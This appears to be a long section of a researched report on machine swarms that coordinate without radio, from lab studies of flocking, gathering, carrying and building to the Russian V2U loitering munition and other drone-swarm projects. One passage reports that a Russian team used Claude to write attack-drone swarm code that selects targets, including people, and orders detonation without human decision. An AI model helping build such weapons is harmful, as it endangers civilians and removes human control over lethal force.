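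Zhang and colleagues trained the network in simulation, with 96 robots sharing each simulated world. They scored it on how well the robots kept to their target speed, avoided obstacles and moved smoothly. They then calculated how a small change in each command would have changed the score, whereas reinforcement learning usually relies on trial and error. A realistic simulation of walking is poorly suited to this calculation, because the forces jump whenever a foot hits the ground. So they simulated the robots' movement realistically, but calculated the corrections as if each robot were a single moving point. This method matched the final score of a standard trial-and-error method with 2% as many samples.

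The robots then behaved in ways that nobody had scored directly. When two of them met head-on, both moved to the right. They paused in the open before entering a passage that another robot was using. On the bridge, two teams of three entered from opposite ends and swapped places. Moving right works only if both robots do it, and all of these robots ran the same network. A group trained separately might learn to move left, so the habit may not work in mixed groups.

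A network trained with one robot at a time and then copied into every robot did worse in crowds. It could avoid obstacles, but its training had never included another robot that was also avoiding them.

In simulation, up to 95 out of 96 robots left a round enclosure through two exits within 36 seconds. The last one got stuck between the exits, where the crowd squeezed it from both sides and it could see neither exit. In a maze, fewer than 3% of up to 512 robots failed. Some backed away suddenly when another robot came into view, then collided and fell. Others caught a leg in the fence.

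The physical evidence is thinner. Zhang and colleagues describe successful runs in all five settings but give no number of attempts and no failure rate. The manufacturer's walking software carried out the network's commands, so these runs tested the learned navigation but not the learned walking. The task also differed from flocking, because each robot had its own goal and the group had to share the space but didn't have to stay together. The five LiDAR drones described earlier are closer to a learned flock, since they had to stay together.

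A learned policy is also harder to adapt. Schilling (2022), in *Vision-based Flocking in Aerial Robot Swarms*, built two systems for drones, one that imitated a flocking program directly from images and one that detected and tracked neighbours. The tracking system separates detection from steering, so engineers can retrain only the detector if the drones get a new shell, or replace only the steering rule if they get a new task. With a single network from image to command, either change means retraining the whole network.

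### When neighbours block the view

In a group of three, each robot can usually see both of the others. In a larger group, a robot's nearest neighbours block its view of those farther away, a problem called occlusion.

Machines block more of each other's view when they crowd together. A round machine with a radius of 0.25 metres blocks about 29 degrees of the view from 1 metre away. Six neighbours at that distance block about 174 degrees, nearly half the circle, and the machines just beyond them cover most of the gaps. If the six move out to 3 metres, each blocks less than 10 degrees and together they block about 57. A tighter group therefore puts more machines within range, but each machine may see fewer of them.

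Schilling, Soria and Floreano (2022), in *On the Scalability of Vision-Based Drone Swarms in the Presence of Occlusions*, simulated 3 to 1,000 agents of that size on a flat plane. Each agent could see up to 10 metres, but could not see a neighbour if another agent blocked any part of it. The agents flew in a given direction while trying to stay about 1 metre apart.

The share of neighbours within range that were out of sight rose from 32% with ten agents to 90% with 1,000. The closest distance between any two agents fell from 1 metre in groups of three to 0.58 metres in groups of 1,000; they would touch at 0.5 metres. Alignment fell from 1, which is perfect, to 0.87, but the swarm did not break up.

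Neighbours that kept appearing and disappearing caused more trouble than neighbours that were simply hidden. When an agent moved slightly, some neighbours came out from behind others and some went behind them. One agent gained or lost sight of a neighbour 32 times in four seconds. Each change shifted the average position it was steering towards, so its course jumped. For this reason, alignment among 100 agents was worst at a spacing of 2 metres rather than in the tightest group. At 2 metres, each agent saw about 23 others and so had more to lose sight of. At 3 metres, only 5% were out of sight.

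One way to steady the agents is to have them ignore most of what they see. The remedy that worked best used Voronoi regions, which divide the plane so that each region contains all the points closer to one agent than to any other. Each agent responded only to visible neighbours whose regions bordered its own. An agent has about six such neighbours on average, spread around it and mostly too close for anything to block its view of them. With this rule, agents in groups of 1,000 aligned almost perfectly and stayed at least 1.13 metres apart.

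Following the six nearest visible neighbours, much as starlings appear to do, worked less well in medium-sized groups. An agent at the edge had all six on one side, where they overlapped in its view. When agents ignored everyone more than 2 metres away, the group split up.

When distance estimates were off by about 30%, agents that responded to every visible neighbour began to collide, while those using Voronoi regions stayed apart even with errors of 50%. Using Voronoi regions also worked with 100 simulated drones that moved realistically and made moderate measurement errors. But the simulations left out false and missed detections, as well as partly hidden drones that a camera might mistake for a single closer drone. The earlier flights used only three real drones, too few to produce this kind of crowding.

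### Lights, markers and outside help

Some teams make the robots easier to see. According to Mezey and colleagues, the first drone swarm to fly without central control or messages relied on ultraviolet markers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Swarm*, used near-infrared light, which is just beyond what people can see. Each of their wheeled robots had a lamp and four cameras with filters that removed 99.2% of the surrounding light, so a neighbour showed up as a bright spot on a dark background. The robots measured distance from brightness instead of size. Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so

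d = √( K t / (N − B) )

where N is the brightness of the spot, B is the brightness of the background around it, t is the exposure time, and K is a constant that the team measured beforehand. Because of the square root, a 10% error in brightness causes only about a 5% error in distance. If the percentage stayed the same, the error would grow in step with distance and not with its square. It would probably not stay the same at long range, where the spot gets close to the background. The lamp also has to look equally bright from all sides. Bare lamps varied by more than 40%, and a diffusing cover cut this to about 10%.

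The average distance error was 2.8 centimetres, and processing an image took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. In a 6 by 8 metre arena, a person drove one robot and four others followed it for two minutes. They moved at up to 0.1 metres per second and stayed about 1 metre apart.

A leader also used the same lamps to flash commands to two followers, which spread out, closed up and returned to their places. This explicit communication is slow. Each command is 11 bits long and is sent five times at 10 bits per second, so the full signal takes about five and a half seconds.

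A steady lamp carries no message, but it depends on the neighbour's cooperation. If a robot's lamp fails, the others lose sight of that robot. Anyone else with a suitable camera can also see the lamp, which matters if the designers gave up radio to keep the swarm hidden.

Chen and colleagues argue that occlusion does little harm in such a group, because only a closer robot can hide a distant one, and the closer robot is the one to avoid. This is true of collisions with the robot in front, but the simulations of 1,000 agents suggest that seeing the closer robot is not enough when robots also steer by more distant ones. Five robots are too few to settle the question.

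Other experiments test a visual rule on real robots but simulate their vision. In *Visual collective behaviors on spherical robots* (Castro, Eloy and Ruffier, 2025), ten ball-shaped robots swarmed and circled using only the position, size and motion of their neighbours in each robot's simulated view. The robots had no cameras, so a camera above the arena located them by their coloured lights. A computer then worked out what each robot would have seen and sent it steering commands over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The computer also added a virtual anchor, a point at the centre of the arena that every robot could "see" even when others were in the way. This anchor kept the robots away from the walls. Castro and colleagues call the method "robot-in-the-loop". It shows that the rule can control real, imperfect machines with a typical delay of 0.6 seconds, but not that the machines could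 have seen well enough to follow it.

In the walled arena, motion capture recorded where the wheeled robots went, but the robots never received its measurements.

### What still limits vision

Ordinary cameras need light. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which detection programs scored only 0.29 out of 1 in poor light, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Robots with their own lamps should cope with darkness, because there is less other light to filter out. Strong sun can overwhelm the sensor because it also contains near-infrared light. Fog scatters a lamp's light, so the lamp looks dimmer and therefore farther away than it is. Shiny surfaces reflect the light and can make a second, false robot appear. The team tested detection only between 300 and 800 lux, which is normal indoor lighting.

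Robots with a narrow view collide with things at their sides. The four-legged robots had a single forward-facing camera, so they often touched the wall beside an exit and then slid along it until the opening came into view. More cameras would help, but they would produce more images to process. Even the drones with four cameras could not see directly above or below, which is one reason they all flew at the same height.

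It is hard to anticipate every object that a drone's network might mistake for a neighbour. A network trained on images of trees and buildings can still fail with a camping table in view. Sharper images would probably help, and would also let a drone detect neighbours farther away, but they take longer to process.

That delay limits how fast the robots can move. The outdoor drones flew at 0.5 metres per second and updated their detections five times a second, so each moved 10 centimetres between updates. They could reliably detect one another up to about 10 metres away. Two drones flying straight at each other at that speed would have about ten seconds, or about 50 updates, to avoid a crash. At 10 metres per second each, they would have half a second, or two or three updates.

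## Can machines share out a task without sending messages?

Sharing out a task is harder than travelling together, where every member can do the same thing. The members have to do different things, or the same thing in different places, and none can tell another which part to take. Researchers have tried it with four civilian tasks: gathering in one place, pushing a box, searching a tank and building with bricks. Gathering is the easiest because there is nothing to divide. Building is the hardest because every brick has to go in the right place and in a workable order.

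### Gathering

Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, gave each robot a sensor that reported only whether another robot was straight ahead. It did not report the distance. The robots had no memory either, so their program could only set one pair of wheel speeds for "yes" and another for "no". The team tried 194,481 combinations of speeds, simulating each one 100 times with ten robots. This was the best:

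| Is another robot straight ahead? | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No** | 70% of full speed, backwards | Full speed, backwards | Backs clockwise round a circle with a radius of about 14 cm |
| **Yes** | Full speed, forwards | Full speed, backwards | Turns clockwise on the spot |

Neither movement takes a robot straight towards the one it has seen, and yet the robots end up together. While a robot is backing round its circle, the centre of the circle is on its left. When it sees another robot, it turns to the right, and the centre swings round from its left towards its front, where the other robot is. When it loses sight of the other robot, it goes back to circling, but round a point closer to that robot. If the other robot stands still, the new distance from the centre of the circle to it is

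d′ = √(d² − 4Rr)

where d is the old distance, R is the radius of the circle and r is the radius of the stationary robot. With these robots, which were about 7 centimetres across, a robot whose circle is centred 50 centimetres away needs at most ten sightings to reach the other one. That takes less than a minute and a half. The formula also works for a round cluster of robots that have already gathered. A cluster has a larger r, so each sighting brings a robot closer to it than a sighting of a single robot would.

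Clusters also merge. When a robot on the edge of a cluster sees no other robots, it backs away and ends up elsewhere on the edge, where it may see another cluster. As more robots do this, the whole cluster moves slowly towards the other one.

Gauci and colleagues ran 30 trials with 40 real robots in an arena of 4 by 2.25 metres. After 15 minutes, all 40 robots were in one cluster in 27 trials. In two others, one robot was outside the cluster, and in the remaining trial the robots were in clusters of 25 and 15. In simulations with up to 1,000 robots, a single cluster formed every time.

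They also offered a proof that two robots always find each other, but Steinberg and Solovey (2025) found a gap in it, which they describe in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*. Two robots can back round the same circle at the same speed and never see each other. In simulation, the rule failed in about 4% of 10,000 random starts. Steinberg and Solovey also proved that every rule of this kind, whatever the wheel speeds, fails for some number of robots in some starting position. For the rule in the table, they cite a deadlock from *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021), in which the robots stand in pairs, back to back. No robot sees another, so each tries to reverse, and its partner blocks it.

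The proof assumes perfect sensors and robots that neither slip nor push one another. In practice, small errors can free a deadlocked pair, and the real trials went well. The rule is reliable enough for most purposes, but nobody can guarantee that it will work from a given starting arrangement.

### Carrying

A large box hides its destination from the robots pushing it. One solution is to post a robot in front to report to the others. Chen, Gauci and colleagues (2015), in *Occlusion-Based Cooperative Transport with a Swarm of Miniature Mobile Robots*, instead used the blocked view as the cue to push. Each robot wanders until it finds the box, drives up to it and looks round for the goal, a red cylinder. If it cannot see the goal, it pushes; otherwise, it follows the edge of the box to another spot and looks again.

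The robots therefore push only from the far side. Each one pushes at right angles to the surface in front of it. On a round box, the robot directly behind pushes straight towards the goal. A robot 60 degrees round from there pushes towards the goal with only half its force and also pushes sideways, but a robot 60 degrees round the other way cancels the sideways push.

Chen and colleagues proved that the method works for any convex shape, meaning one without dents. Two lines drawn from the goal just touch the box, one on each side, and the hidden part of the edge runs between the points where they touch. If robots fill this part evenly, their combined push is the same as if they all pushed at right angles to a straight line joining those points. This push may be well off the direct course, but it always brings the centre of the box closer to the goal, because the two points lie on opposite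 sides of the line from the goal to the centre. As the box moves or turns, a different part of its edge becomes hidden, and the robots shift with it.

The robots even divide up the job of lookout. In a row of pushing robots, neighbours block the view of those in the middle, so only the two at the ends need to check for the goal. When an end robot sees the goal, it leaves, and the next one in the row becomes the lookout.

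Twenty robots using the method delivered a round, triangular or long rectangular box in 43 of 45 trials. In the other two, the box ended up against a wall. The paths were 9.5% to 32.6% longer than the shortest possible, depending on the box's shape. The proof assumes an unlimited number of tiny robots that react at once, and most of the real paths differed a good deal from the predicted ones. The long box sometimes stalled with a short side facing the goal. That side was 13.5 centimetres wide, barely enough room for the two robots needed to move it.

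The method has other limits. With some shapes that have dents, the robots' combined push moves the box away from the goal. The robots also cannot control which way the box faces when it arrives. If a wall hides the goal from every side of the box, every robot pushes, whichever side it is on.

Chen and colleagues got round walls by having a person drive a robot made to look like the goal, which the other robots followed with the box in all 20 trials. *Occlusion-Based Object Transportation Around Obstacles With a Swarm of Miniature Robots* (Queiroz and MacRae, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a person, though it has so far been tested only in simulation. When a robot loses sight of the goal, for example by rounding a corner, it stops and turns the same colour as the goal. Other robots then treat it as a goal. More robots can do the same farther along, until a chain of these sub-goals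 leads from the box to the real goal.

Twenty simulated robots moved a square box round one wall in all 50 trials, and round two walls in 47. Five robots got the box round one wall in two trials, but never round two walls. With so few robots, often only one or two were pushing while the rest were still looking for the box or standing as sub-goals.

Queiroz and MacRae describe their method as free of communication, which seems wrong. A robot changes colour so that others will read it as a goal, which makes the colour a message, though a very short one. The original method is free of communication by the same test, because its robots don't push the box as a signal to others.

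### Searching

In a search, robots need to spread out, then come together when one of them finds something. *Implicit coordination for 3D underwater collective behaviors in a fish-inspired robot swarm* (Berlinger, Gauci and Nagpal, 2021) describes work with seven fish-shaped robots, each 13 centimetres long, in a tank 1.78 metres square and 1.17 metres deep. Each robot had two blue lamps at its tail, one above the other, and two cameras with a view of almost everything around it. It estimated its neighbours' positions from how their lamps appeared in its images.

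The robots use one rule both to spread out and to gather. Each robot moves away from neighbours closer than a target distance and towards those farther away, taking a weighted average over all the neighbours it can see. With a target of two body lengths, the robots spread through the tank, and with a target of three-quarters of a body length, they bunched up and the group became about 80 times as dense. A robot can switch from searching to assembling by changing only its target distance.

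In the search test, the robots spread out until one detected a red light in the tank. That robot began to flash its lamps, and when the others saw the flashes, they stopped spreading out and gathered around it. They could see where the flashes came from, so they did not need to be sent a position.

Flashes can also draw robots into a common rhythm. In a separate test, each robot counted up to a flash every 15 seconds. Whenever it saw another robot flash, it skipped ahead by the square root of its current count. On a count to 15, a robot that had reached 9 would jump to 12, while one that had reached 4 would jump only to 6. Robots that were nearly due to flash therefore caught up soonest. All seven were flashing together within 105 seconds, although they were slowed down at one point by forming two groups with competing rhythms.

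Berlinger and colleagues call all of this implicit communication. The term fits the steady lamps, which stay on whatever the robot is doing. But a robot that has found the target flashes because its designers wanted the others to respond, so the flash is an explicit message, roughly "come here". The robots therefore needed a message to share the discovery, though not to spread out.

The test was small, using only seven robots in a clear tank. Each robot processed only two images a second, and neighbours sometimes hid one another or made the readings noisy. A robot whose view was blocked at the wrong moment could miss the call.

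### Building

When termites build a mound, each worker responds to what others have already built, no matter who built it or how long ago. This is stigmergy, like the ants' scent trail described earlier, except that the mark is the work itself. The unfinished mound is a record of the work so far and determines what a worker can usefully do next.

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) applied this to small climbing robots that build with foam bricks. A robot picks up a brick, climbs onto the structure and follows a one-way route across it. It puts the brick down at a spot where the surrounding bricks meet certain conditions, then climbs off and fetches another. The conditions are needed because a robot can climb only one brick at a time, and bricks laid in the wrong order could create a step too high for any of the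 robots.

Suppose the design is a hill of three columns, one, two and one bricks high. The rule might be that a robot adds a brick only where the design includes one, and only if that column would then be no more than one brick higher than the columns beside it. The first robot puts a brick on the left. The second finds that brick and puts the next one in the middle. The third cannot add the top brick yet because the right-hand column is still empty, so it puts a brick there. The fourth adds the top brick. No robot needs to have met the others or to keep count of the bricks.

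Like scent, a brick lasts, so a robot that arrives an hour later or was facing the wrong way can still read it. But a misplaced brick also stays, and later robots would take it as part of the structure.

Only a few robots worked together in the demonstrations. *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, an account from Harvard's Wyss Institute, which developed the robots, reports that they built several kinds of structure and recovered when the structure changed unexpectedly during the work. A robot that broke down or had to leave did not affect the others, though one that broke down in the middle of the only route presumably would.

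The robots shared out the bricks themselves, but a person chose the design. Before the robots started, a program turned the design into rules that were guaranteed to produce that structure if the robots followed them. Werfel and colleagues note that researchers understand how to find rules for a chosen result less well than how to observe what a given set of rules leads to. The guarantee does not specify which robot lays which brick. It also covers only the original design, so a change of plan halfway through would probably mean new rules for every robot.

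According to *Self-organizing robots*, a news report on the project, a central system with a view of the whole site, or robots that communicate often, can work more efficiently and recover from problems sooner. Nagpal suggested that the best arrangement may lie somewhere between central and decentralised control.

### What robots cannot learn by watching

A robot can see what its neighbour is doing, but it has to guess what the neighbour will do next. In one layout in Queiroz and MacRae's simulations, a wall stood between the box and the goal, with an equally good way round either end. The robots had no way to agree on a route, so some of them sometimes turned into sub-goals at both ends, and the others pushed the box one way and then back again. Twenty robots delivered the square box in 76% of trials, and thirty did no better. When a single robot led the others along a route planned in advance,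 they delivered it every time. They took 26 seconds on average, compared with 228 seconds for the successful trials without a leader.

Priorities are also hard to communicate without messages. When one of the fish-like robots flashes, it calls every robot that sees the flash. It cannot call two robots while the other four keep searching, and if two robots find something at once, neither can show that its discovery is more urgent. Different flashing patterns could carry this information, but then the robots would be using a code.

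Robots that don't exchange messages can't learn about events out of their sight unless those events leave a mark. Gauci and colleagues proved that if the one-bit sensor has a limited range, no choice of wheel speeds can guarantee that the robots gather, even if they all start out connected through robots within range of each other. For example, suppose each robot turns on the spot until it sees another and then drives towards it. Three of these robots stand in a row, each just within range of the next. If the middle robot sees the third before it sees the first, it drives towards the third and out of range of the first. The first robot then keeps turning for ever, because it can't find out that the others have left.

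The robots also cannot easily agree that they have finished. A robot in the middle of a complete cluster sees a neighbour and turns on the spot, as it would if the neighbour were on the other side of the arena, so the gathered robots keep searching and using up their batteries. Gauci and colleagues suggest that a robot could go to sleep after turning for long enough, and wake now and then to check. This would save power, but the robot would still have no way to tell whether any others were missing. Detecting completion should be easier for robots that build structures, since one that walks the whole route and finds nowhere to put its brick can conclude that the structure is complete.

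In the gathering trials, a timer stopped every robot after 15 minutes, whether or not they had all gathered. In the trial that ended with two clusters, the researchers switched the robots back on, and the clusters merged about three minutes later.

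## Have swarms without radio been used outside the laboratory?

The only serious candidate is the V2U, a small winged drone that Russia has used to attack Ukraine since early 2025, sometimes in groups. Some analysts think the drones in a group stay together by watching one another, but nobody has proved it. The three camera-guided drones described earlier flew outdoors, but only in an experiment. The military swarms that Russian companies have advertised depend on a data link.

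The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that can search an area before diving at a target and exploding. According to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate first spotted it at a public display in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024. It was first known to be used in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. In mid-May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio who examines captured drones, estimated that 30 to 50 were being used each day.

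### What captured drones contain

*Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) summarised the findings that the intelligence directorate published on 9 June 2025. The drone carried a mobile network modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator, so a pilot could fly it using its camera feed. It had only one satellite-navigation module, which the directorate took as a sign that Russia was relying less on satellite navigation because Ukraine jams it so effectively. The directorate assumed that the drone finds its way by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the ground.

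The directorate also stated that the V2U can search for and choose targets by itself. If so, it is an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The wreckage contained a computer powerful enough for image recognition, but this supports the claim only indirectly, because a pilot could still have chosen the target on a given flight. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that it was unclear what the drones had been trained to attack.

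Drones captured later had no modem. In September 2025, Beskrestnov wrote that he had examined a third V2U without one, and concluded that the drone no longer had any communication channel (quoted in Telegraf's *Загроза майбутнього*, 2026). Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a study for the American think tank CSIS, puts the change slightly later. It reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Both accounts could be right if the maker left the modem out of some batches over the summer.

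This is the best-established fact about the later V2U, though the two accounts are not fully independent, because Bondar cites Beskrestnov's posts among her sources. It means nobody could steer those drones over the mobile network after launch. The drones might still have been able to signal to one another, because small computers often have short-range radio such as Wi-Fi, either built in or added on a tiny card. Beskrestnov's conclusion rules this out only if he checked for that kind of radio too.

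### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

Most of the evidence that V2Us act as a group comes from Beskrestnov. On 24 May 2025, he reported that a "swarm of seven" had attacked Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. By his account, the drones apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a depot of the parcel company Nova Poshta, and people at a nearby market. They formed a circle and then dived. He said colours painted on their wings helped the drones identify one another and stay in formation.

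Early accounts of the attack differ. The Long War Journal has photographs of wings painted in several colours, while Calibre Defence mentions markings on only one of the seven drones and calls the attack an "attempted strike". Neither outlet says whether Beskrestnov watched the attack, saw film of it or relied on witnesses. Bondar is more definite, writing that the seven drones departed from a planned mission when they detected the vehicles and civilians, and formed the circle autonomously. Establishing this would require seeing the mission plan, which is unlikely unless the plan survived in a drone's memory.

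Flying in a circle is also weak evidence of coordination, as the earlier example of the six dots showed. Without responding to one another, seven drones running the same program might each circle the same market and then dive. Pilots might also have steered them. The V2Us that Ukraine captured in the following weeks still had modems, which allowed manual control.

Footage would not necessarily show whether a person or software was steering. Bondar gives the example of the Lancet, another Russian loitering munition. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, said it had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and the upgraded Lancet's advertised abilities suggested that software had guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

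Beskrestnov is better placed than most to judge the V2U, since he has handled the wreckage and works closely with the Ukrainian military. But he is a single source from one side of the war. Glavred's *ШІ та швидкість до 1000 км/год* notes that he has advised Ukraine's president on defence technology since July 2026, so his statements since then are close to official ones. In August 2025, after a reconnaissance version of the V2U had appeared along the whole front, he was still asking how the scouts and the attack drones worked together in a swarm, which he called the most important question for him (Fakty, *Розвідник з ШІ*, 2025).

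### Painted wings or a radio link?

The Long War Journal presumed that the drones could communicate through their mobile-network or Wi-Fi equipment. The guess was reasonable in June 2025, when every published description of the V2U included a modem. Messages over the mobile network would have to pass through a mast, so the group would depend on coverage near the front, while Wi-Fi could connect nearby drones directly. But the outlet cited no intercepted signal, and Ukrainian intelligence had not addressed swarming.

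Bondar's preferred explanation is that each drone's camera picks out the markings painted on the other drones' wings. She suggests that the drones fly at different heights to keep one another in view. She describes formations of six or seven in which, if air defences bring one down, the rest take evasive action and then regroup. Her summary lists coordination by visual markings among the behaviours observed on the battlefield, but in the body of her study she calls the role of the markings an inference that she cannot confirm, and that more cautious description fits the evidence better.

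Coordination by painted markings is at least plausible. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* gives the drone a wingspan of about 1.2 metres, so at 50 metres it would fill about 1.4 degrees of another drone's view. In daylight, an ordinary camera could probably pick out a patch of colour that size. A bigger obstacle is the drone's speed, which the same article puts at 60 kilometres an hour, more than 30 times as fast as the outdoor drones in the published experiment. It helps that drones flying side by side close on each other much more slowly than that, but circling and then diving is harder than level flight.

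The paint may also help launch crews tell the drones apart, or help the developers identify them in test footage.

The main difficulty is that the evidence of group behaviour and the evidence of radio silence come from different drones. The only group attack described in detail took place in May 2025, when V2Us probably still carried modems. Drones without modems turned up from about September, and the findings about them come from examining individual wrecks. To count as a swarm without radio, the same drones must have acted together and had no radio link at the time.

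Checking every circuit board in the wreckage of several drones from one group for a transmitter or receiver would largely settle this. The software might be even more useful. Beskrestnov has already read part of it, since he told Fakty that the program in captured drones listed an attack version, a scout and a courier. If it also contains a recogniser trained on the wing markings, and steering instructions that use its output, there would be little doubt about what the paint was for. If examiners searched the whole program and found neither, Bondar's theory would be doubtful.

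Radio monitoring could also test the idea. If receivers close by picked up no transmissions while a group manoeuvred together, that would be strong evidence for visual coordination. Signals between the drones just before each change of formation would suggest a radio link. The receivers would have to be close because a short-range link is too faint to pick up from far away.

If V2Us follow one another by sight, they probably share a weakness of the simulated wheeled robots, which sometimes followed a robot that had lost sight of the group. A V2U that lost its neighbours in smoke or during a sharp turn could lead the drones behind it astray.

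### Harm to civilians

If Beskrestnov's account is right, the best-known possible example of a radio-free swarm is an attack on a village market. Neither the Long War Journal nor Calibre Defence gives casualty figures. Bondar writes that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, but does not say how many there were. In September 2025, Beskrestnov again referred to attacks on people gathered at a market. Telegraf reported on 1 January 2026 that a V2U had hit an industrial area in Kharkiv's Kholodnohirskyi district that day and that the consequences were still unknown.

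The Long War Journal offers two explanations for what happened at Velykyi Burluk, assuming that the targets were civilian and that the drones chose them. The software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because Ukrainian troops often travel in them. According to Calibre Defence, the distinction is hard to draw from the air because, while a howitzer or an armoured vehicle stands out, a soldier's car looks like any other unless the drone detects people in uniform getting in.

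A third possibility is that a human pilot chose the market as the target through the modem. In that case, we would learn little about the software from the attack.

Without a radio link, an operator cannot correct a drone's mistakes in flight. For this reason, one expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects that operators will still be needed, at least to guide a drone to the right area before it begins to search. He gave the example of a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own, which could make an error along the way and end up threatening civilians or its own side.

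Drones that hunt alone raise the same concern, and they seem to be spreading faster than drones that hunt together. In an interview for Новини.LIVE's *Флеш* on 29 October 2026, Beskrestnov said that Russia now uses AI in the V2U, the Lancet, a cheap attack drone called the Molniya and some versions of the long-range Geran. Ukrainian forces near Zaporizhzhia were recording dozens of Molniya attacks a day that involved AI, and a drone launched from Crimea had found and attacked a Ukrainian port by itself. Glavred quotes his warning that somebody could launch a thousand drones and leave them to look for targets.

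Even a thousand drones would not be a swarm if each searched alone. The October reports cover navigation and target recognition, and add no evidence about the painted wings. On 10 November 2026, LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026) still described swarming as the next step for drones.

### Groups that share data

Several other Russian projects are called swarms. Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026) and Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công* report that Rostec, the state arms corporation, tested a group of attack drones in 2026. Kronshtadt, a private manufacturer, has promoted swarms since 2021. CNews' *В России научились управлять роем БПЛА без подключения к интернету* (2026) describes a civilian system that engineers at Novosibirsk State University have built to find people lost in forests.

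| | Group size | Link between drones | What a person does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V2U** | Two to about seven | Disputed | Launches the drones; could also steer the early versions | Wreckage and one observer's reports |
| **Rostec** | Up to 10 | Shared data | Confirms the target | The maker's account of a test |
| **Kronshtadt** | Up to 10 small drones, managed by a larger one | Continuous data exchange | Plans the mission and designates targets | The maker's concept, with no confirmed use |
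| **Novosibirsk** | Several | Optional | Sets each drone's route and task | The developers' account |

In Rostec's test, the first drone to find a target sent the target's position to the others, and they attacked together. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports that onboard software can set the order of attack and assign a drone to record the result without the operator. Soha, a Vietnamese outlet, reports that the drones attacked only after the operator had confirmed the target. Both accounts can be true if the software divides up the tasks and a person approves the target. Both repeat claims from Rostec's own announcement and don't show how the system would perform against jamming.

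Kronshtadt's plans were more ambitious. Its Grom, a large unmanned combat aircraft, was to manage a group of small drones that could swap tasks in flight and replace one another, including a lost leader. Bondar found no publicly verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm, and the Ukrainian military personnel she consulted could not confirm any use of one. In 2023, Kronshtadt announced that another manufacturer would help it develop swarm-control software, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own efforts had failed. At an arms exhibition in 2024, the company showed only a revised airframe, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

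Russia readily sends experimental and half-finished systems into combat, and Ukrainian specialists examine what they shoot down, so a working swarm would probably have left some trace. Bondar's argument is therefore stronger than one based only on a lack of sightings.

The word "swarm" is misleading for the Novosibirsk system, because its drones coordinate only when they have a link. An operator gives each drone a route through an app, and the task is stored on board, so the drones need no connection after take-off. Each one photographs the ground every second and looks for people in the pictures. If a drone finds somebody and has a link, it can signal the others to stop searching and go home. Without a link, the others finish their stored routes, as drones in a light show do, and the crew collects the photographs when they land.

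Russia's long-range attack drones have instead gained radio links. In *Very difficult to defeat*, Moroziuk (2026) reported on 21 October that drones carrying cameras and connected by mesh networks were making precise strikes on Kyiv. The mesh lets operators see far beyond the range of one transmitter, but it also emits a signal that defenders can look for.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by the American AI company Anthropic, describes a less advanced project. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, had been using Anthropic's model Claude since mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The code included a shared memory and a way for the drones to keep coordinating after losses. It also let them select targets, with "person" as one category, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team connected its simulation over a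 mesh network and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Its members said they were funded by Russia's defence ministry and two other Russian bodies, which Anthropic could not verify, and Anthropic did not consider them a state entity. It banned their accounts. Anthropic's evidence comes from the team's use of Claude, so it shows intent and a fair amount of working code, but not that a finished swarm flew or was used in combat.

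### Why defenders resort to interception

Jamming radio messages can cut a drone off from its pilot or from other drones, but it does not affect a drone that does not rely on messages. Jamming satellite navigation may still throw such a drone off course, but much less if it can recognise the ground below.

Many drones depend only partly on a radio link. The pilot of a Molniya marks a target on the screen, and if the link then fails, the drone continues towards the target by following the image. Bondar reports that all the mass-produced versions have some form of this feature. Jamming can stop such a drone only before the pilot marks the target. Russia and Ukraine also counter jamming by controlling drones through long optical fibres, which radio noise cannot affect. As Calibre Defence points out, each drone on a fibre needs its own operator, while a group that flies itself would not need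 one for every drone.

Defenders can also make the cameras less useful. Fighting may change the ground so much that it no longer matches the stored pictures. Beskrestnov says some drones navigate at night by the lights along main roads, and Новини.LIVE reports that he has suggested Ukraine may have to bring back blackouts, especially of street and road lighting. Darkness would make navigation harder, but it would not stop a drone that had already found its target.

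Telegraf calls interceptor drones a cheap defence against the V2U and almost the only effective one. Ukrainian units have used them successfully, as in the interception reported in *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence*. They first brought down AI-equipped Molniyas in July 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026).

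Interception is slower than jamming. One jammer can affect every radio-controlled drone within its range, but defenders have to hit seven silent drones separately. They also have to find them first, and they can locate a drone that transmits nothing only by radar, sound or sight. Beskrestnov says autonomous drones may fly just 20 to 40 metres above the ground, where radar has trouble detecting them. The V2U can end its flight in a nearly vertical dive, so an interceptor has to reach it before the dive begins.

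By June 2025, Beskrestnov was reporting that the V2U's developers had begun to train it to dodge interceptors. If Bondar is right that the surviving drones in a group scatter when one is shot down, the first successful interception would also make the others harder to hit.

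## How much faster than people do machines react, and why does it matter?

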